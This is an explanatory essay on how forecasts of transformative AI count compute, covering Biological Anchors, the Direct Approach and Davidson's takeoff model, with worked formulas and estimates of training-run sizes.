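# Counting compute in AI progress forecasts: the largest training run, the industry total and research compute

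## What forecasters count when they count compute

Many forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive start from computing power, or compute. Transformative AI means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A typical forecast estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system and projects the year somebody will have that much. Forecasters disagree about how much is needed and about which compute to count as available. Some count the compute of the largest single training run. Some start from all the AI chips in operation and divide them among companies. Others count all the compute a company uses for research, of which the run behind a released model is only a part.

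### Why compute at all

Forecasters start from compute because it predicts, within limits, how capable a model will be, and because outsiders can count it. A language model is first pretrained to predict text, and the usual measure of its success is the loss (lower is better). The scaling law in Hoffmann et al. (2022) predicts the loss from the amount of compute and data. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a lab can then use the loss to forecast how capable the model will be after pretraining.

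The relationship seems to hold for practical skill too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared training compute with time horizon in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines of similar slope over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope they use, 0.454, means that ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. The evidence covers only two families, many of the horizons were imputed from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten a little at the top.

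*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models five decades of AI research output as a function of computing resources and labor. In the fitted equation, a 1% increase in computing resources raises output by 0.2%, compared with 0.8% for the same increase in labor. Compute is still the main driver of progress in this model because it has grown so much faster than the number of researchers.

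Chips are also physical goods, and buying, housing and powering them leaves records that have no equivalent for a lab's ideas. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The case for watching single runs weakened in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. The strongest models may have used more. McCandlish still concluded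 that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders had expected and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, though he also called compute a foundation of AI research. If both remarks are right, forecasters have reason to give less weight to the size of a single run and more to the compute used for research.

### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of operations in it, so 10^26 FLOP is a quantity of work. A chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

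A final training run is the run that produces a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts both pretraining and post-training as part of this run, but not the experiments that came before. Post-training is the later stage, which includes reinforcement learning and turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The largest training run is the final run that used the most compute of any in the world up to a given date.

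R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models: final runs, experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models it never releases. It excludes the compute that serves customers. Final runs are a small part of it, about a tenth of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 by Denain and Wu's account. The rest is experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides that remainder into compute for experiments and compute that runs AI systems as research workers. The distinction used to be negligible, but OpenAI said in a July 2026 statement, quoted in the paper, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

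Forecasters count installed chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts a chip to H100e by dividing its theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two H100e, regardless of its memory or networking.

The world compute stock is all AI chips in operation, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The total depends on how long chips are assumed to take to install and on which chips are counted. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future,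 counts only chips above a performance threshold just below Nvidia's A100, the best chip of 2021.

A lab's share of the stock means the chips it uses, whether it owns or rents them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Cloud companies also run the two labs' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this compute could change a lab's total by 10 to 25%.

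### From the world's chips to one run

The three counts are nested, and a single product connects them:

C = W × s × r × f × p × u × T

Here C is the compute of the largest run in FLOP and W is the world stock in H100e. The lab that trains the model has a share s of the stock, and uses a share r of its chips for R&D and a share f of those for the final run. Each H100e has a peak speed p. Utilization, u, is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve, and the run lasts T seconds. The following numbers are invented, except for the peak speed, which is rounded from the H100's specification for 16-bit arithmetic.

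| Factor | Value | Running result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World compute stock | 10 million H100e | 10,000,000 H100e |
| One lab's share | 10% | 1,000,000 H100e |
| Share of the lab's compute spent on R&D | 50% | 500,000 H100e |
| Share of R&D compute in the final run | 20% | 100,000 H100e |
| Peak speed per H100e | 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Utilization | 30% | 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second |
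| Running time | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

Forecasters who count the industry total use only the first two rows of the table. Those who count research compute stop at the 500,000 chips that do R&D, or multiply that number by chip speed, utilization and time to get FLOP. Only those who count the largest training run need every row.

Several of these factors are easy to get wrong. The share in the final run must cover the same period as the running time. In the example, a fifth of the research chips are busy for 100 days, which is only about 5% of the year's research chip-time. Denain and Wu estimate shares from spending over a full year, so those shares need a running time of a year. Using 100 days instead would shrink the compute estimate almost fourfold. Numerical precision can also introduce a factor of two, because the H100e compares chips at 8-bit precision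 and many runs use 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast.

A training run's share of spending also differs from its share of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If a final run takes 10% of spending and achieves twice the utilization of the experiments, it accounts for about 18% of the FLOP.

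For forecasting, the growth of the product matters more than its level. The logarithmic growth rate of a product is the sum of those of its factors. The speed of an H100e is fixed by definition, so if the shares, the utilization and the running time also stay constant, the largest run grows exactly as fast as the lab's R&D compute and the world stock. A forecaster who restates the requirement in the matching unit will then get the same date from any of the three.

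A lab's share of the world's compute can grow, but it cannot exceed 100%. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two labs together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their chips every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly faster than the industry's. Forecasters who projected only the largest training run would extend the fourfold growth past this limit.

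### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means that the same number of operations produces a better model each year, because researchers improve both the methods and the data. Cunningham and colleagues define the algorithmic level, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so A triples when the requirement falls to a third. In one measure they mention, the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

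Effective compute is the product A × C, with A set to 1 in some base year. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year and A triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. A lab using the base year's methods would have needed three times the operations to get the same model.

The growth rate of A is very uncertain. Estimates for pretraining in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year from their time-horizon data. When the compute used in training runs grows four- or fivefold a year, algorithms could account for anything from a small part of the combined growth to most of it.

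A more basic problem with A × C is that some innovations save more compute in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. The replacement of the LSTM, an older network design, by the transformer behind today's language models looks like a real case. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the gain was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Part of what researchers have measured as growth in A may therefore come from larger runs. If so, a forecaster who slows the growth of C but keeps A growing at its historical rate would project too much progress.

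### How research becomes algorithmic progress

Some forecasters simply extrapolate A. Others derive it from the resources that go into research, with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. It is called an ideas production function. In the version that Whitfill and colleagues use, the resource is experiment compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is how fast the algorithmic level rises, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures the returns to doing more research at once. With λ = 1, doubling the experiments doubles the progress; with λ = 0.5, it multiplies progress by only 1.4, perhaps because parallel projects repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β were zero, a constant amount of experimentation would raise A by the same percentage every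 year. With β above zero, that percentage keeps falling unless E grows.

The long-run growth rate takes a few lines to derive. Write g_A for the growth rate of A, g_E for that of E, and k for the constant of proportionality. Dividing the equation by A gives

g_A = k A^(−β) E^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the rate at which g_A itself changes:

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ g_E − β g_A

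The growth rate of A is steady when the right side is zero, which happens at

g_A = (λ/β) g_E

In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute, E. If A grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new compute can compensate, and growth slows; if A grows more slowly, growth picks up. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because they say half of any gap closes within months. That is right if λ is near 1 and E quadruples each year, which gives a half-life of about six months. With the same growth in E but λ = 0.3, the half-life would be 20 months, long enough to matter in a forecast of a few years.

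One estimate puts the ratio λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that value, A grows 3.7-fold a year if experiment compute quadruples every year, and 1.9-fold if it only doubles. A therefore depends much more on compute here than in a forecast that extrapolates A by itself.

However, economists use the formula to infer the ratio from the growth of A, so the ratio is no better known than that growth. Cunningham and colleagues take both A and the total research effort to be tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1. The same calculation gives 2.1 with the tenfold growth in A that Epoch AI's author favors.

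Leaving researchers out of the model also affects the result. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues include both researchers and compute as inputs, with about two-thirds of the weight on researchers, and they put the growth of OpenAI's staff at 1.6 times a year. Under those assumptions, the 3.7-fold growth of A drops to about 2.1-fold. The main version, which has compute as its only input, also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more chips.

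The equation does not specify whose experiments belong in E. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) treats ideas as something everyone can use at once, citing machine learning's open research norms. If that is right, the whole field shares one A, and every lab's experiments contribute to it. Labs have since become more secretive, and most do not disclose even the size of their training runs. To the extent that labs keep their methods secret, each has its own A and its own E, and the industry total overstates the experiments that contribute to any one lab's A.

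The difference may still have no effect on the forecast. A permanent, one-time doubling of E raises the eventual level of A but not its long-run growth rate, and a forecaster who fits k to past progress will get a value that offsets the doubling. Counting the industry instead of one lab therefore changes the projected growth only if the two grow at different rates. Two questions to ask of any forecast built on compute are how the forecaster treats rival labs' compute and how much the choice of count changes the predicted date.

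## Biological Anchors: a forecast from the largest training run

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast based on the largest training run while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) first estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model (TAI stands for transformative AI), and then when somebody could afford a single run of that size. One run is a sensible unit because a developer needs to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called this the most informative forecast of its kind, though he saw its many uncertain assumptions as a weakness.

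### From the brain to a training run

The "anchors" are biological quantities, mainly the computation done by the human brain. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, because 2020 network designs seemed less sophisticated than the brain. That makes 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", roughly the time the model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second.

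The next quantity is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Processing between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second would match the pace of human speech and reactions. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

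The training requirement follows from a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α

F is the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K P^α is the number of data points needed to train the model, which grows as a power of P according to a scaling law. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point. It is short if feedback on the model's performance arrives almost immediately, as in predicting the next word, and long if the result of an action shows only after months.

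Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, so her median requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, even the lower figure amounts to more than 30 million years of experience.

Her case for short horizons is that a model could learn ordinary jobs from quick feedback. For example, a developer could train a model on general text, then on transcripts of customer service calls, and then on ratings of its replies. A call lasts several minutes, but the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said, so the model would get useful feedback long before the call ended. The case for long horizons is that a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole human generations, and feedback on those could take years.

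Cotra gives the most weight to three of the report's six hypotheses, the short, medium and long horizons. Under the Lifetime Anchor, training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. The Genome Anchor bases the number of parameters on the number of bytes in the human genome, and the Evolution Anchor counts the computation performed by all the animal brains that led up to humans. Cotra moves some probability away from the lowest FLOP levels and reserves 10% for the possibility that training would need far more FLOP than any of the six hypotheses implies. The result is a single probability distribution over the FLOP that a transformative training run would have needed with 2020 methods.

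### The year one run becomes affordable

The second step multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar. In the report's inputs, the most expensive run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the sum doubles about every two years after that. A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. With t for the year, the largest affordable run is

C(t) = 10^9 × 2^((t − 2025)/2) × 4 × 10^17 × 2^((t − 2025)/2.5)

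| Year | Spending on the run | FLOP per dollar | Largest affordable run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP |

Spending cannot double forever, so Cotra caps it at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumes will grow 3% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses the same cap and puts it at $233 billion for the United States in 2021. On that figure, spending reaches the cap in 2042 or 2043. The largest affordable run grows 1.87-fold a year until then, but only 1.36-fold a year afterwards, because the budget can rise no faster than the economy.

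The report also limits FLOP per dollar to about 10^24, which the price trend reaches in the late 2070s. With both limits, the largest affordable run in 2100 is about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. This is well short of the 10^38 median for long horizons, so those scenarios can arrive this century only if algorithms improve.

The model treats better algorithms as reducing the compute required. To find the probability for a given year, Cotra lowers the whole distribution of compute requirements by the algorithmic progress expected since 2020 and takes the share that lies below the largest affordable run. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* lists the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra has described the median as about 2050 and close to her overall view at the time. Strictly, the model forecasts when the run becomes affordable, and somebody would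 still have to decide to pay for it, prepare it and carry it out.

Two years later, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that a less capable model could be transformative and that short-horizon training might be enough to produce it, both of which reduce the FLOP required. She had also found recent progress surprisingly fast. She still compared the required FLOP with the compute used in a single training run.

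### What the count leaves out

Cotra's spending figures cover only the final training run. The report accounts for the rest of a project, including earlier experiments and researchers' time, with a ratio of the whole project's cost to the final run's cost. Cotra estimates that this ratio was 10 to 100 in 2020 and expects it to fall to between 2 and 10 as more expensive runs give developers more reason to economize on everything else. The accompanying spreadsheet has no row for the ratio, so a user who disagrees with it has to adjust the spending figures by hand.

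The ratio has not fallen as far as she expected. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which implies a ratio of a little over 10 even without salaries. Including salaries would raise it further. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* attributes 29 to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to staff.

The size of the multiple matters most near the spending cap. If a final run costs 1% of GDP, the whole project costs 2% of GDP with a multiple of 2 and 10% with a multiple of 10, which is a much stronger assumption about what anyone would pay. A lab with a fixed budget that cut the multiple from 10 to 2 could make its final run five times larger, equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at 1.87-fold a year.

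Biological Anchors counts only the largest training run, so ten labs that each train a model with 10^26 FLOP count the same as one. Rival labs affect the forecast only by changing how much somebody is willing to spend on that run. Competition may push a lab to spend more on its next run, or it may divide customers and chips among so many labs that none can afford the run a single company could. A user of the spreadsheet has to combine both effects into one doubling time for spending.

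The forecast was most wrong about algorithmic progress, a trend that Cotra takes from outside the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching the 2012 performance of a network called AlexNet took about 44 times fewer FLOP in 2019, a halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize a narrow benchmark more directly than they can optimize transformative AI. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

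Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts her rate at about 30% a year, compared with the 200% measured in a review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. The retrospective explains the gap by saying that AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already made the easiest gains, while harder tasks left more room for improvement.

In a rough calculation, this input can move the forecast by more than a decade. Suppose that a transformative run needs 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods, the median for short horizons. If methods never improved, the run would become affordable in about 2041. If the requirement falls 1.3-fold a year from 2020 on, the date is 2035, and if it falls threefold a year, the date is 2028. This calculation doesn't limit the total gain from algorithms, although the spreadsheet lets users do so. No plausible change to the spending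 input alone moves the date as far, but the threefold rate is only one estimate within a very wide range.

Astral Codex Ten also compares expected and observed growth in effective compute as a whole, which were 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year. The expected figure presumably reflects the years before 2025, when the report projected that spending would rise quickly. The inputs for the years after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.4-fold a year, so the gap would widen if the recent pace held.

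The model doesn't connect algorithmic progress to the resources that produce it, which is a larger problem than a wrong number that can easily be replaced. If a lab doubled its experiments or stopped them altogether, the projected date would not change.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI published a similar forecast, the Direct Approach, in 2023. It also measures compute by the largest training run, but uses a scaling law for loss instead of biological anchors.

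A language model's loss has a floor, because human text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. The gap between a model's loss and that floor measures how much its text differs statistically from text by people. It is also the rate at which an ideal judge gathers evidence about whether a person or the model wrote a passage. If the gap is 0.01 natural-log units per token (a word or part of one), a judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so an ideal judge needs about 220 tokens, and a real judge needs more.

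More training compute narrows the gap between the model's output and an expert's, so the judge needs a longer text to tell them apart. The argument is that if a model's output is indistinguishable from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, for example, the model could do the work of writing one. Epoch AI treats the compute needed for this as an upper bound, because a model might automate the job without imitating people so closely. It then projects spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra does, to estimate when one run will be large enough. With the default settings at release, the median date was in the 2030s.

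The Direct Approach avoids guesses about brains and genomes, but it depends more than Cotra's model does on the assumption that pretraining loss tracks useful ability. Later reasoning models made that assumption less plausible.

### The forecast against actual runs

Cotra's 2020 forecast of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training run in 2025 was good for an estimate made five years ahead. The largest run in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI was the only company that some observers thought might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but other estimates put that run closer to 10^26, so Cotra's figure lies between the two.

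Her dollar figure was somewhat high. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. Epoch AI's study of training costs found that the cost of final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027, two years later than in her inputs. But her inputs have spending double every two years, which is only 1.4-fold a year. If the faster trend continued from 2027, spending would reach the cap of 1% of GDP in about 2034, eight or nine years earlier than she assumed.

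Her formula gives 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026 and 1.4 × 10^27 for 2027. Labs have not published the numbers needed to check this. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, her compute forecast will still be about right after seven years.

The connection between the largest run and the best model has held up less well. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made extra post-training so effective that a lab could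 cut pretraining roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that previously spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more post-training data and more time, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to nearly double, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but a forecaster tracking only the largest training run would have seen no progress at OpenAI between the two models.

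Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. While post-training was a tiny part of the total, expanding it took little extra compute. Once it becomes a large part, tripling it takes almost as much extra compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

Other state-of-the-art models also used far less compute than the growth of the largest training runs would suggest, though GPT-5 was an extreme case. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period. Some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat the best models of competing labs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the state-of-the-art models of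 early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). Cotra's inputs for that year put the cost of the largest training run far higher, at $1 billion.

The pattern persisted in December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained how most of that year's Claude models could stay below 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, summarizes his reasoning. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability, so a run's total compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. A developer might even stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement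 learning all use it.

At the 2026 price in Cotra's inputs, 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. That is less than 2% of Josh You's estimate of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, although that spending also covers serving customers.

None of this refutes the 2020 method outright. The method uses the largest training run in the world, so small Claude models do not reduce its count. In Cotra's terms, the reasoning techniques and the efficient Claude models lowered the compute requirement. It fell much faster than she assumed, because of work that her count does not include.

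### Why forecasters still count it

The first argument for forecasting from the largest training run is convenience. In its summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI explains that treating compute as the key bottleneck lets a forecaster replace a vague question about intelligence with a quantity measured in FLOP. A very large run uses many chips for months, so outsiders can estimate its compute even if the lab publishes nothing. They have far less evidence of how a lab divides its chips among hundreds of experiments.

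Outsiders' estimates of training compute can still be badly wrong. Nesov had estimated that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26. The argument that outsiders can observe training compute was stronger when labs published the size of their models.

FLOP are also comparable over time, unlike dollars and chips. A run of 10^23 FLOP in 2020 involved as many operations as a run of 10^23 FLOP today, whatever the hardware cost, so forecasters have a long series to extrapolate from. However, it has become harder to decide which computation counts as part of a run. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model that learns from text generated by a larger one should include the larger model's training. If so, some recent models that seem to have taken little compute would have much higher totals.

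The best argument for the count is that scaling laws connect it to capability. This connection holds well while methods stay the same but is weak when they change. Kaplan compares OpenAI's models by their loss and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the figures 机器之心 reports, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137, while the reasoning model o3 has a worse loss, 0.902, but a better score, 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

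Loss also falls unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Scores on the capabilities index have not sped up as much. Larger runs and better methods both lower the loss, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone which of them caused the change.

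Effective compute is meant to account for this by crediting better methods, and the approach does reasonably well with a realistic rate of algorithmic progress. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, the projected date moved from 2043 to 2030. But a forecaster who counts only the largest run has to get that rate from another source. The count excludes the compute used for the experiments, synthetic data and trial runs that Kaplan credits with much of the progress.

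## The Full Takeoff Model and GATE: one run drawn from a world supply

Biological Anchors assumes that algorithms improve at a fixed rate no matter how much research anyone does. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced that fixed rate with a model of research. In his Full Takeoff Model, capability still depends on the effective compute of the largest training run, and the amount required still comes from Cotra's estimates. But the training run now uses a fraction of the world's supply of compute, which is also needed for research and for running finished AI systems.

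Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes two main changes to Cotra's method. In the new model, hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending, and AI does part of the world's work, including research, before it can do all of it. Two years later, Epoch AI built a similar mechanism into GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which covers the whole economy. Both models treat the world's AI research as a single pool.

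### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson's main question was how long "takeoff" would last. He defines it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the brain does, so working out why a pipe leaks counts but tightening the joint does not. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. On this definition, automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

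Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 methods, full automation would take a training run of 10^36 FLOP and 20% automation a run of 10^32, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The *Takeoff speeds report* offers only weak and conflicting evidence for this gap. Extrapolated benchmark scores of the GPT models suggest that the hardest benchmark takes four or five orders of magnitude more training compute than the easiest. Brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap. If the correlation between brain volume and IQ carried over to AI, a model ten times larger would gain about 110 IQ points, for 10 to 100 times the training compute. But AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so a scale based on human intelligence probably understates the gap. Davidson finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

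The crossing time is the gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give these rates:

| Source of growth | Previous decade (orders of magnitude per year) | While crossing the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More spending on the largest run | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
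| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The slides use a slightly smaller gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, which takes about 2.7 years to cross at this speed. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median crossing time was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Better algorithms account for more than half the growth during the crossing, so the three-year figure depends more on research than on the raw size of the run.

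### The share of the world's compute in one run

Davidson breaks the largest run down as follows:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × world spending on compute × fraction used for the run

Software is the algorithmic level A from the first section. The fraction is the product s × r × f, where s is the lab's share of the world's compute, r is the part of that share that goes to R&D, and f is the part of R&D compute used in the final run. Davidson does not model these three separately. Two labs merging and one lab running fewer experiments have the same effect on the largest run if they raise the product equally.

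In 2023 he estimated that the fraction could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that only a 10- to 100-fold increase would remain by 2030. He expects it to rise fast once investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he assumes happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. According to his summary for Open Philanthropy, the fraction then grows about threefold a year until it reaches a cap. (The growth rate printed beside that figure, 72% compounded continuously, only doubles the fraction each year, and his back-of-the-envelope crossing time uses this slower rate.) A few years after investors wake up, one run uses about 10% of the world's compute. From then on, spending on the run can grow only as fast as world spending on compute, which doubles about every three years.

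The fraction matters most in the fastest scenarios. If the gap is only one or two orders of magnitude, developers could cross much of it by moving existing chips into one run, without waiting for new factories or better algorithms.

However, 10% of the world's compute is a lot for one run. In the invented example in the first section, the lab had 10% of the world's chips and its final run used 1%. With the same internal split, the lab would need every chip in the world for its final run to use 10%. Even if it put half of its R&D compute into the final run instead of a fifth, it would still need 40% of the world's chips. Davidson's figure implies that compute becomes much more concentrated, or that a lab gives up most of its experiments and customers for one model.

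By December 2026 there was little sign of either. The roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, at 30% utilization and 16-bit precision. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1% of that. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 0.1%. Spending on compute has surged, as Davidson expected, but labs have not concentrated the compute in single runs.

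### From automation to research and back

The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, the effective compute of the largest run determines which tasks AI can do. If there is enough compute to run the AI at scale, it takes over those tasks and people move to the ones that remain. The economy then produces more, so more money is available for chips. More research also gets done, which makes chips cheaper and algorithms better. All of this makes the next run larger.

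If AI automates a fraction x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated work than people did, but the extra gain shrinks as the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, automation multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by 1.25 to about 2. Davidson uses the same formula for the amount of research done in a year.

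The model uses the ideas production function described in the first section to convert research into progress, separately for hardware and software. Each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar in hardware, but only 1.25 doublings of A in software. The software figure corresponds to λ/β and is somewhat above the 0.95 estimated for OpenAI, though that estimate takes experiment compute as the only input, while Davidson's covers research as a whole.

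Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years if people do all the work and about five if AI takes over tasks as it becomes able to do them. The median in the random simulations is shorter still, partly because their typical gap is smaller and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Software research uses the world supply of compute in two ways: to run AI systems as researchers and to run experiments. Davidson lets the first use grow quickly to about 20% of the world total after investors wake up. He assumes that in most of the economy, certain tasks need machines that no amount of thinking can replace. Compute for experiments plays the same role in software research, so the input to his ideas production function combines experiment compute, E, with cognitive work by people and AI. A shortage of E could therefore hold back progress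 even with an unlimited number of AI researchers.

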